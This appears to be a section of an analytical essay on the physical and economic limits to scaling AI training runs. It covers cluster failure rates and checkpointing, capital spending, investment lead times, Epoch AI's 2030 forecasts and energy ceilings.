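If T is 50,000 hours, a single accelerator runs for almost six years between failures, but a cluster of 100,000 stops every half hour.

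Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) shows that this value of T is realistic. Over 54 days, a run on 16,384 H100s had 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 came about every three hours:

54 × 24 hours / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

T ≈ 3.1 × 16,384 ≈ 50,700 hours

This T covers everything that stopped the run, including software and network faults, but Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. The run still made progress more than 90% of the time.

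Developers limit the damage by saving the state of the run at intervals, called checkpoints. After a fault, the run goes back to its last checkpoint. If checkpoints are too frequent, saving them takes too much time, and if they are too rare, each fault destroys more work. Let s be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, r the time to restart and M the average time between interruptions. The best interval between checkpoints is √(2sM), and

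share of time lost ≈ √(2s / M) + r / M

The table uses Meta's failure rate with two illustrative sets of recovery times.

| Accelerators | Time between interruptions | Lost with a 10-second save and 5-minute restart | Lost with a 1-second save and 10-second restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 7% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 27% | 4% |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | nearly everything | 16% |

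A cluster of a million accelerators would fail again before it finished restarting, unless its owner shortened the restart. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run, with 3.7 million accelerators, a fault would occur about every 50 seconds.

Google has shown that fast recovery works on a large scale. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a run that hardware failures interrupted several times an hour. When part of the system failed, training continued without it at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption delayed the run by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines had taken ten minutes or more. The accelerators spent 93.4% of the run computing.

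An accelerator occasionally returns a wrong number without reporting an error, so training continues and the all-reduce spreads the mistake to every copy of the model. Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to such silent data errors. Google repeats any training step whose results look suspicious and compares the two calculations to find the faulty chip. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, and about 6% of the repeats revealed a real hardware error. Google now finds a faulty chip within minutes, while earlier runs could lose many hours.

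Patel says technicians have to remove about 15% of newly installed Blackwell accelerators, though sometimes they only need to plug them back in. This is one of his arguments against data centres in orbit. An operator would have to test the accelerators on the ground, take the system apart and launch it. If that took six months, the accelerators would lose a tenth of a five-year working life.

OpenAI has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, so faults are evidently manageable at that size. For clusters of a million or more, the evidence comes from simulations. In one by Google, Decoupled DiLoCo kept 1.2 million chips doing useful work 88% of the time. Faults waste a larger share of computing time as clusters grow, but better software can recover most of the loss without new factories or power lines.

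### Spending

Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt is higher than others. Epoch AI (2026) expects the complete 1.5-gigawatt Colossus 2 site to cost $58 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. An older estimate in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* is $10 billion for the buildings, $20 billion for the chips and $3.5 billion for a gas power plant. Even in this lower estimate, the power plant is only about a tenth of the total, which explains why developers will pay for inefficient generators if they get them sooner.

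In March 2026, SemiAnalysis put the year's capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $600 billion. After the companies reported their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware gave a figure of about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment puts worldwide spending on AI data centres at almost $1 trillion. Part of the money is for later years. Google, for example, is paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

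If FLOP per dollar keeps doubling every two years, as Epoch AI assumes, spending that grows 77% a year buys about 2.5 times as much computation each year as the year before. That is close to the growth lithography would allow, and again well below the growth of training runs.

Money could also limit growth before the supply of lithography machines does. At $50 billion per gigawatt, reaching Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion a year, about 14 times what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add about a gigawatt a week by 2030, which alone would cost $2.6 trillion a year.

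### Longer lead times

Epoch AI argues in an article on investment that large projects will slow growth because they take longer. A company that isn't sure a thousandfold expansion would pay for itself will probably expand tenfold, sell the resulting product and then decide whether to continue. The larger the investment, the longer the company waits to learn how the product sells.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
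|---|---|---|
| Rent accelerators | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy accelerators | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in scale. Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. Without longer lead times, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030:

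15 × 2.2^t = 1,000, which gives t ≈ 5.3 years

With the added delays, which accumulate as the company expands, Epoch AI expects a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035. The date is rough, since near the end of the article Epoch AI puts the increase at eight months per factor of ten instead of a year, and says it could be as little as four.

Events since then only partly fit the argument. Patel says that Anthropic signed fewer contracts than it could have because it feared going bankrupt if revenue was lower than expected, and then ran short of capacity when revenue soared. For about four months, suppliers also refused to sign with OpenAI because they doubted that it could pay. Both cases show uncertain returns slowing investment, as Epoch AI predicted.

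But Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, committing to later steps before seeing the returns from earlier ones. Data centres can also be built faster than the table suggests. Amazon has built some in eight months, and Colossus 1 took 122 days. Chip factories are harder to speed up, so the table's last row is probably the most reliable.

The argument applies to a company's total hardware, so a developer can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a while by taking accelerators away from other work. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one or two years.

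### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each main constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Power would run short first, then chips.

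A run of that size is 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times as much power. It assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double their efficiency again and that training would last three times as long:

5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) × 27 megawatts ≈ 6 gigawatts

In the central case, US data centres would have 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. The best-supplied company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts. If training did not get longer, the run would need 17 gigawatts, more than twice that amount.

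Epoch AI's forecast for total power was too low. Worldwide AI capacity reached 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment says almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, which suggests about 22 gigawatts there. With data centres adding 21 gigawatts in 2026, the country will probably reach the forecast figure for 2030 about three years early. The estimates for single campuses, 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, have been more accurate so far. New Carlisle has just passed 1 gigawatt, and the largest current project should pass 2 in 2028.

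Epoch AI's assumption that one company would own 10% to 40% of the accelerators also looks reasonable. Epoch AI later found that Google, the largest owner, held about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

It is harder to tell whether the training runs themselves are still growing fourfold a year. If they had grown at that rate since Grok 4, the largest run in November 2026 would be about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in about two months at 40% utilization, but no published estimate shows that anyone has done so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that, if the trend continues, the largest run in late 2027 would use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. Only one site on Epoch AI's list should be that large by the end of that year.

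The data estimate is also hard to check, because developers of closed models rarely publish the size of their datasets. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a training run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the forecast run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would also need images, video, repeated text or synthetic data. Data could therefore become scarce before the end of the decade even if power and chips do not.

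### The distant ceiling

Forethought's research note leaves aside cost, regulation and construction time, and asks how far chip production could grow before it ran out of energy. Forethought starts from an estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. It supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply 3,000-fold:

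100 × 3,000 = 300,000

Forethought calls this about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's light with panels in space would add about nine more.

AI has already used some of the first factor. The world consumes electricity at an average rate of about 3,500 gigawatts, so the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 would use almost 1% of that at full power. AI's share could therefore rise ten- to thirtyfold instead of a hundredfold.

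The factor of 3,000 is a theoretical maximum. Reaching it would require collecting roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, including what falls on oceans, farmland and clouds. Solar power would partly avoid the waste heat that Shams warned about, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but dark panels would add some heat by absorbing light that the Earth now reflects.

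At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, training runs would become 100,000 times larger, or five orders of magnitude, in seven to eight years. At twofold a year, about as fast as Patel's estimate for lithography allows, this would take about 17 years. A run 100,000 times the size of Grok 4's would use 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, slightly above Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline estimate of the latency wall.
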